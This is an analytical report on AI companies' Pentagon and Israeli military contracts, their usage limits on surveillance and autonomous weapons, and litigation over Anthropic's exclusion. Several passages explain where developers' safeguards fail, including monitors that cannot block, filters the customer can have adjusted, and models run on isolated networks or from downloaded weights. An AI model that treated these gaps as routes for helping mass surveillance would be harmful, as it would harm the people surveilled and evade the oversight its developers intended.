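A broad reading could affect many other suppliers. For example, if a drone maker programs its aircraft not to take off near airports, and the Pentagon fears the limit could stop a mission, the company has arguably manipulated the design to deny a use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA represents technology companies and filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so it is not neutral, but the concern follows from the text. The best reply is that the Pentagon must also find that an exclusion is necessary and rule out milder measures. These requirements protect suppliers only if courts examine the Pentagon's findings closely.

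#### Speech or a contract term

On free speech, the majority reached a different conclusion from Lin on nearly the same facts. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas had a low opinion of the insults in Hegseth's post, but found that the post was mainly about the "all lawful uses" clause.

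Both judges based their conclusions on what had changed just before the designation. Lin considered the restrictions old and the publicity new, whereas Katsas thought the advocacy was old and the refusal was new. The timing doesn't show which judge was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position.

Michael's memo supports both readings, because he complains in it about Anthropic's terms and its supposed wish for an approval role as well as about its behaviour in the press. When motives are mixed, the outcome can depend on the legal test. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to show that the speech caused the exclusion.

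The two courts also judged different actions. Katsas and Rao reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is a plausible response to a supplier that rejects a key term. Lin also had to consider a government-wide ban and an order to private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Those two actions are much easier to explain as retaliation than as part of a contract dispute.

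The majority also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons and given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its opening brief that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. Lin, by contrast, had relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August, which required the Pentagon to give a company notice before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

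#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, and so did not need to decide whether the action also violated the First Amendment. Henderson had already called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

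According to a summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Henderson's dissent argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, since that was the majority's position. The dissent matters because it would decide the case on the narrowest ground. A court that agreed with Henderson could strike down the designation without addressing Hegseth's motives.

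### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic expected to lose far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. It told the California court that the full set of orders would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

The damage to Anthropic's business began before Lin issued the injunction in late March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors started to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

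The forecast of billions came from Anthropic's own executives, who had every reason to make the harm look large. The government offered no figures of its own, but cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. That reasoning is fair for the orders she had blocked, but the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic evidently could grow while excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. The greater danger to its business was the attempt to cut it off from every government agency and every company that works with the military.

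It is also unclear how much Pentagon work Anthropic has lost. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, and the judge attributed this to the injunction.

The dispute also hurt other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. They also feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or hearing. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned that the orders would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's dangers.

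### Dealings over Mythos

The government kept working with Anthropic during the lawsuits. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

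Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model in one agency while its lawyers were defending the company's exclusion.

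Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. Officials might answer that they could use Mythos to find software flaws, check its findings and still not trust Claude in a weapon or targeting system. But the government gave the court no evidence to explain the difference. The episode also suggests that a developer can refuse some military uses and remain a government supplier if its model is useful enough, though few developers have such a model.

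### Where the case stands

Both rulings can take effect because they concern different orders. The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with defence contractors on projects unrelated to the Pentagon.

After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision in a rehearing en banc. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases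 since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but the split between the judges and the novelty of the designation make a rehearing more likely than usual.

The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's view of the First Amendment, and it would also hear any appeal of Lin's final judgment. The Clearinghouse still listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November, so the parties had not settled it by then.

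## What terms did other developers accept from the Pentagon?

OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused, but they attached different limits to it. xAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon earlier in February 2026. On the evening of 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, Emil Michael had called Sam Altman two days earlier, while still negotiating with Anthropic. Google reached its agreement in April.

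### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two red lines closely match Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

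The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than these red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", and forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may rule out very little. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons, which repeats a requirement in the directive and implies that the Pentagon may use AI in such weapons.

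The clause on high-stakes decisions also applies only where existing rules require a human to approve the decision, so the Pentagon may automate any decision that no such rule covers.

On surveillance, the original text committed the Pentagon to following the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and several other rules, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work. The text also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Understanding AI objects that all of these rules were in force when the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of millions of Americans, a programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

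#### The March amendment

OpenAI published stronger surveillance wording on 2 March. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

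The amendment left the weapons clause unchanged but addressed the main complaint about surveillance, that the first version only required the Pentagon to obey the law.

OpenAI says the contract also protects its limits against later changes in the law, because it refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published text gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for the surveillance laws. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026) therefore thinks the contract arguably locks in the weapons policy, but is confident that it does not lock in the surveillance rules. This matters because the Pentagon is due to update the directive, though the current version requires so little human control that preserving it would achieve little.

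#### Safeguards besides the wording

OpenAI relies on its technology and staff as well as the contract. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to drones by radio.

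OpenAI also controls what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that detect forbidden uses. It promises not to supply models without guardrails. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. OpenAI describes its safety researchers as "in the loop", though this does not appear to mean that they approve individual operations. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

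OpenAI presented these safeguards as an improvement on other developers' reliance on usage policies. thezvi, who draws partly on private sources, replies that Claude Gov already had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers working with the customer. OpenAI's arrangement may still be stronger if the contract guarantees the safeguards, but the company has not published the clause that gives it control of the safety stack.

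Contract documents released in September show only some of the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

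Another document contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both called the document a draft, and that OpenAI said it had rejected the request. But The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. A government lawyer had also confirmed that it was the signed contract, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard this. It is unclear what OpenAI signed, but by its own account the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

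### Google's agreement

Google confirmed on 28 April that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The deal extends an existing contract and provides access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the models. It does not include custom work.

Under the clause quoted by The Next Web, Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, target selection included, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Lawyers usually write "shall not" when they want to forbid something. The clause looks broader than OpenAI's, which does not name target selection.

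The phrase about human oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google has no objection to mass surveillance with "appropriate" human oversight, a term the contract does not define.

Google also gave up powers that OpenAI says it kept. Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, takes this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", the same condition Hegseth had demanded of Anthropic.

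Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, considered Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

Google defended the agreement in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, saying it supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and vehicle maintenance. It called access to its commercial models on standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and restated its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Few people would object to the Pentagon using Gemini to translate documents, but the agreement does not limit it to the uses Google listed.

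### xAI and the companies that joined in May

xAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems. Understanding AI describes the deal as placing few restrictions on military use, and the public record contains no xAI red line comparable to OpenAI's. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." He had an interest in making his own company look principled by comparison, but nothing that xAI has published contradicts him.

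On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". Michael said it would have been irresponsible to depend on one supplier, and that the Pentagon had looked for others after learning that its existing partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

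The eight contracts may not be identical. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) cites a person familiar with one of them, who said it called for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. The source did not name the company. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in March.

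Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July asking for the full text of all eight contracts. She wanted to know whether the terms differed, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies something it had refused Anthropic. The documents released in September do not resolve either question. They contain no oversight section for Google or xAI, but they cover those companies' earlier prototype agreements, and The Intercept was still waiting for their classified contracts.

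On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By early December, neither OpenAI nor Google had announced any further change to its clauses on surveillance or weapons.

### The clauses compared

The table sets the known terms beside the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

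| Developer | Use named | Forbidden or "not intended"? | Does the limit add to existing law? | Who judges a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Domestic surveillance | Forbidden if intentional | Probably, for bought data | The Pentagon first; OpenAI says it can block uses or terminate |
| OpenAI | Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | No | As above |
| OpenAI | High-stakes automated decisions | Forbidden where law or policy requires human approval | No | As above |
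| Google | Domestic mass surveillance | "Not intended" | Not enforceably | The Pentagon; Google has no veto |
| Google | Autonomous weapons, including target selection | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | Not enforceably | The Pentagon; Google has no veto |
| xAI | None made public | Neither, as far as is known | No known limit | Presumably the Pentagon |
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Yes | Anthropic, according to Tillipman |

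The last column may explain why the Pentagon accepted red lines from OpenAI that sound much like Anthropic's. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. An officer who wants to use the model decides on the spot whether the use is lawful, and any dispute comes later.

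Bullock suggested another explanation, that the Pentagon did not care much about the red lines and was lashing out at Anthropic's leaders. Both explanations could be true, since the Pentagon could have preferred OpenAI's structure and also been more willing to compromise with a company it liked better.

### An example: location data bought from a broker

Many phone apps record where their users go, and companies called data brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location data on the residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, and wants an AI model to analyse it.

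#### What the law allows

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's location records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which had bought databases of Americans' phone locations without a warrant, concluded in an internal memo that the ruling does not apply to data it buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy such data in bulk, and that using AI to analyse it could amount to mass surveillance.

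*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) says that no independent court has ruled on these purchases. The executive branch has not published its legal reasoning either. A court might extend *Carpenter* to purchased data. Until then, the Pentagon can treat the Tulsa project as lawful, and an "all lawful uses" clause with no other limits would permit it.

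US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of them were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans.

OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said after the original deal that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought such data, which suggests otherwise. Anthropic's negotiations had also stalled over this kind of data. According to reporting summarised by Understanding AI, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse Americans' GPS coordinates, card payments and search histories. Michael said instead that Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon staff from looking people up on LinkedIn.

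#### What OpenAI's clause adds

OpenAI's March amendment goes beyond current law because it explicitly mentions purchased data. How much it prevents depends on what the Tulsa office asks the model to do.

The clause almost certainly forbids the office from using the model to trace one citizen's movements through the year, because that would be deliberate tracking of a US person with commercially acquired information. A resident on a temporary work visa might not have the same protection, since FISA counts only citizens and permanent residents as US persons.

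The office could instead ask which phones were near a certain street on 2 March. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how the department might defend such a request. The lawyer would argue that analysing location records the Pentagon already owns is not surveillance, because FISA defines surveillance in terms of acquiring communications. He would also argue that a single search of the whole database is not "tracking", which implies following a particular person, or "monitoring", which implies continuing over time.

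The amendment's wording weakens part of this argument. The clause prohibits surveillance through the "use" of commercially acquired information, and that word would have little purpose if using bought data could never count as surveillance. Carson's point about single searches is harder to rebut, because the clause does not define "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson nevertheless thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, and Bullock called it significant.

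If the office is looking for foreign agents and the model also profiles the Americans they met, the Pentagon could say that it did not intend to monitor those Americans. EFF points out that the government has for years called its collection of Americans' communications incidental. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract also covers foreseeable side effects.

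OpenAI replies that the amendment makes its ban on domestic surveillance explicit and that the Pentagon shares its aim. It also says its safety stack and staff provide protection if the wording fails. A Pentagon spokesman would presumably agree that they share this aim, but Carson's exercise shows how two parties could sincerely support the same clause and still disagree about the Tulsa searches.

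The exclusion of intelligence agencies keeps the Defense Intelligence Agency from using OpenAI's models under this contract. It doesn't cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, because the command is not an intelligence agency. Laperruque also asks whether an excluded agency could get another Pentagon office to run a search for it.

#### What the other contracts add

Google's agreement would give the residents of Tulsa less protection. The Pentagon could argue that a search for phones on one street is not "mass" surveillance, or that an analyst oversaw it. Even if it lost both arguments, the clause states only that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini this way. If Gemini's filters blocked the search and the Pentagon considered it lawful, Google would have to help adjust the filters.

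Nothing public suggests that xAI's contract would prevent any of the searches. Anthropic meant its red line to stop the large-scale analysis, even if it was legal. According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to let the Pentagon use Claude for work under FISA, but not to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans.

### Why Google's staff lost in 2026

The Google employees who opposed the April agreement asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, rather than asking for better clauses. In a letter quoted by Quartz (2026), they argued that this was the only sure way for Google to avoid involvement in harms such as mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, because the military might otherwise use the models for these without the employees' knowledge. On classified networks cut off from the internet, Google cannot see what the Pentagon asks Gemini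 or how it uses the answers.

The letter had more than 580 signatures when it reached Pichai on 27 April. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents as well as senior DeepMind researchers. About a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google confirmed the agreement the next day and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but Google kept the agreement.

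In 2018, about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations led Google to let its Project Maven contract expire. The 2026 protest was smaller, which partly explains why it did not have the same result, but the conditions were also very different.

Employees have less bargaining power. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that companies hope AI can replace some engineers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

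Refusing had become riskier for Google too. In 2018 it gave up a contract worth a few million dollars, and the Pentagon did not punish it. But by April 2026 the Pentagon had tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. The threat of retaliation seems the strongest of these explanations, since Google's leaders would have had to consider it even if thousands more employees had signed.

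Protest helped to persuade OpenAI to strengthen its contract's surveillance clause, a change it announced within three days of signing the original deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, which helped to make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's critics were asking it to change a contract it wanted to keep, which was easier to grant than the refusal that Google's staff demanded. They also had support from customers, whereas the Google agreement attracted much less public attention.

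## Can a developer enforce a refusal after delivery?

The Google employees who opposed the classified agreement warned that their company would not see what the Pentagon did with Gemini. Anthropic already could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect its two red lines.

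### What remains of the three layers

Suppose an analyst asks Claude to build a file on everyone who attended a demonstration. On the commercial version, Claude may refuse because of its training, real-time safeguards may block the request, and Anthropic can close the account under its usage policy.

Claude Gov has weaker protections:

- **Training** still shapes the model's answers, because its effects are part of the model and go wherever the model goes.
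- **Real-time safeguards** are reduced to a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- **The usage policy** still applies, with fewer restrictions, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit".

Only the model's training could stop the analyst when the request is made. But the model may not be able to tell whether the people being studied are Americans, whom Anthropic's red line protects, or foreigners, whom its terms allow the Pentagon to study. The model couldn't always refuse without failing at permitted work, or always comply without crossing the red line.

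Anthropic also has to train a replacement to change how a deployed model behaves, because it cannot patch a model the way a software company patches a program. If Anthropic learned in March that analysts were profiling demonstrators, it could offer a stricter model in the summer, but the Pentagon could decline to install it.

### Four places to run a model

A developer's power to enforce a refusal depends mostly on who controls the computers that run the model. The table compares four common settings.

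| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own public service | Prompts and answers, within its privacy rules | Single requests and whole accounts |
| Another company's cloud | What the cloud provider and customer agree to share | Access, usually with the provider's help |
| A government's isolated network | What the customer chooses to report | The supply of future versions |
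| The user's own computer, from downloaded weights | Nothing, unless the user publishes the work | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

When a customer rents a model through another company's cloud, the cloud provider knows who the customer is, but possibly neither it nor the developer knows what the customer is doing with the model. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on clouds that other companies run.

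Microsoft knows how much storage its cloud customers use and which services they buy, but it promises not to read their files when it investigates misuse.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The AP found that the military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. The military then checked this material against its own AI systems for choosing targets.

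Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. After interviews with dozens of employees, it announced in May that it had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It concerns Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency.

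Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but it wanted to store the calls of millions. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a segregated area inside Azure. Several sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military was keeping 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

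Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Microsoft estimated in internal documents that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance and had worked with the unit on cybersecurity. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware. The source said the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files, and that the surveillance was easy to infer from this.

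#### What Microsoft could inspect

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

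Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft stored the data on its own machines but relied on a newspaper to learn what it was. Its "no evidence" statement in May was weak reassurance, because reviewers who never open a customer's files can easily miss what is in them. The second review had the same restriction but did better, probably because the investigators knew from the reporters' allegations where to look.

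The journalists' account still rests largely on anonymous sources. Microsoft has confirmed only parts of it, and not the claim that the archive was used to choose targets. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its records.

#### What ended and what continued

Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* shows that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also continues its cybersecurity work for Israel.

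Smith did not name the unit that lost access. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report, says Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that most of Microsoft's contract with the military remained intact.

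The unit had time to prepare, because Microsoft announced its second review on 15 August, almost six weeks before it said it had cut off the services. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian as reporting that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

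The surveillance seems to have continued without Microsoft. An Israeli security official said the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, though officials have an obvious reason to play down a loss, and moving so much data must have taken time and money.

Microsoft also lost some of its local managers over the affair. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left in 2026 after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the investigators asked whether the office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, and its computing units have already moved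 much of their work to Amazon and Google.

### The terms of Project Nimbus

Israel had tried to prevent Amazon and Google from doing what Microsoft did. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes a +972 investigation, describes leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract.

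Under the reported terms, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even if that use breaches their terms of service. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The officials who drafted the contract worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead a company to cut Israel off.

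Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these conditions. A supplier that insists on being able to enforce its policy can therefore lose business to one that doesn't, long before any misuse occurs.

#### What Google knew

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report, written before Google bid for the contract, which warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. In a second report, written after it won, Google noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading that favoured the government would prevail.

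Google had also hired a human rights consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reports that the consultants advised Google not to sell AI tools to the Israeli military, to check that customers used the services as intended, and to write its AI principles into the contract. At the time, those principles still excluded weapons and some surveillance. Israel did not add them to the contract, and Google did not withhold its AI tools from the military, although it had done so in other countries.

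#### Can Google suspend the service?

Google has repeatedly said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which the only terms that apply are a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service." The Finance Ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with Google's standard ones.

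The New York Times found evidence in Google's favour. According to company documents it reviewed, Israel accepted that Google could suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. This seems to contradict the leaked contract, but the two could be compatible if Google can suspend customers only for narrow offences, such as spreading computer viruses. Google's second internal report supports that reading. In it, Google rated the risk of a violation as relatively low because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself", which is an odd way to assess a military customer unless the policy was mainly about viruses and illegal images.

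The final Nimbus contract is better evidence of the companies' obligations than Google's internal summaries. An Israeli Finance Ministry lawyer also said, shortly after the companies won the contract, that the tender requirements did not let them end the service. Google probably has much less power to enforce its policy under Nimbus than its public statements suggest.

Other terms make it harder for foreign investigators to examine Israel's data in secret. If a court orders Google or Amazon to hand over data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must reportedly send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount is based on the dialling code of the country that issued the order, so an American order (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. Google said the idea it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong", and Amazon denied having any process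 for getting around confidentiality orders. Neither company said whether it had ever made such a payment.

### Licences on open weights

A cloud provider can at least switch off its own servers, but Meta had no such option when Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) revealed that institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a tool on its Llama model. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes the tool, ChatBIT, as a version of Llama adapted for intelligence, situational analysis and mission support. ChatBIT appears to have outperformed comparable models in demonstrations, but this does not show that any army unit used it in operations.

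Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese Researchers Develop Military AI Model Using Meta's Llama* quotes Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, as saying that any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Meta had no account to close and could not recall the model files. The project came to light because the researchers had described it in academic papers, and Meta would probably never have known about it otherwise.

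Chae and colleagues explain why taking such a user to court would be difficult too. An ordinary open-source licence only gives permission, so it can take effect without the user's agreement. But a usage policy imposes duties, so the developer generally has to show that the user agreed to them or at least had proper notice. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

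The developer could argue instead that a user who ignores the licence infringes its copyright. But copyright protects what humans create, and a model's weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. No court has settled whether copyright covers them, and Chae and colleagues think it probably does not. Even if it does, users can adapt a model, or train a new one on its answers, and it is unclear how far the original restrictions would apply to the resulting model.

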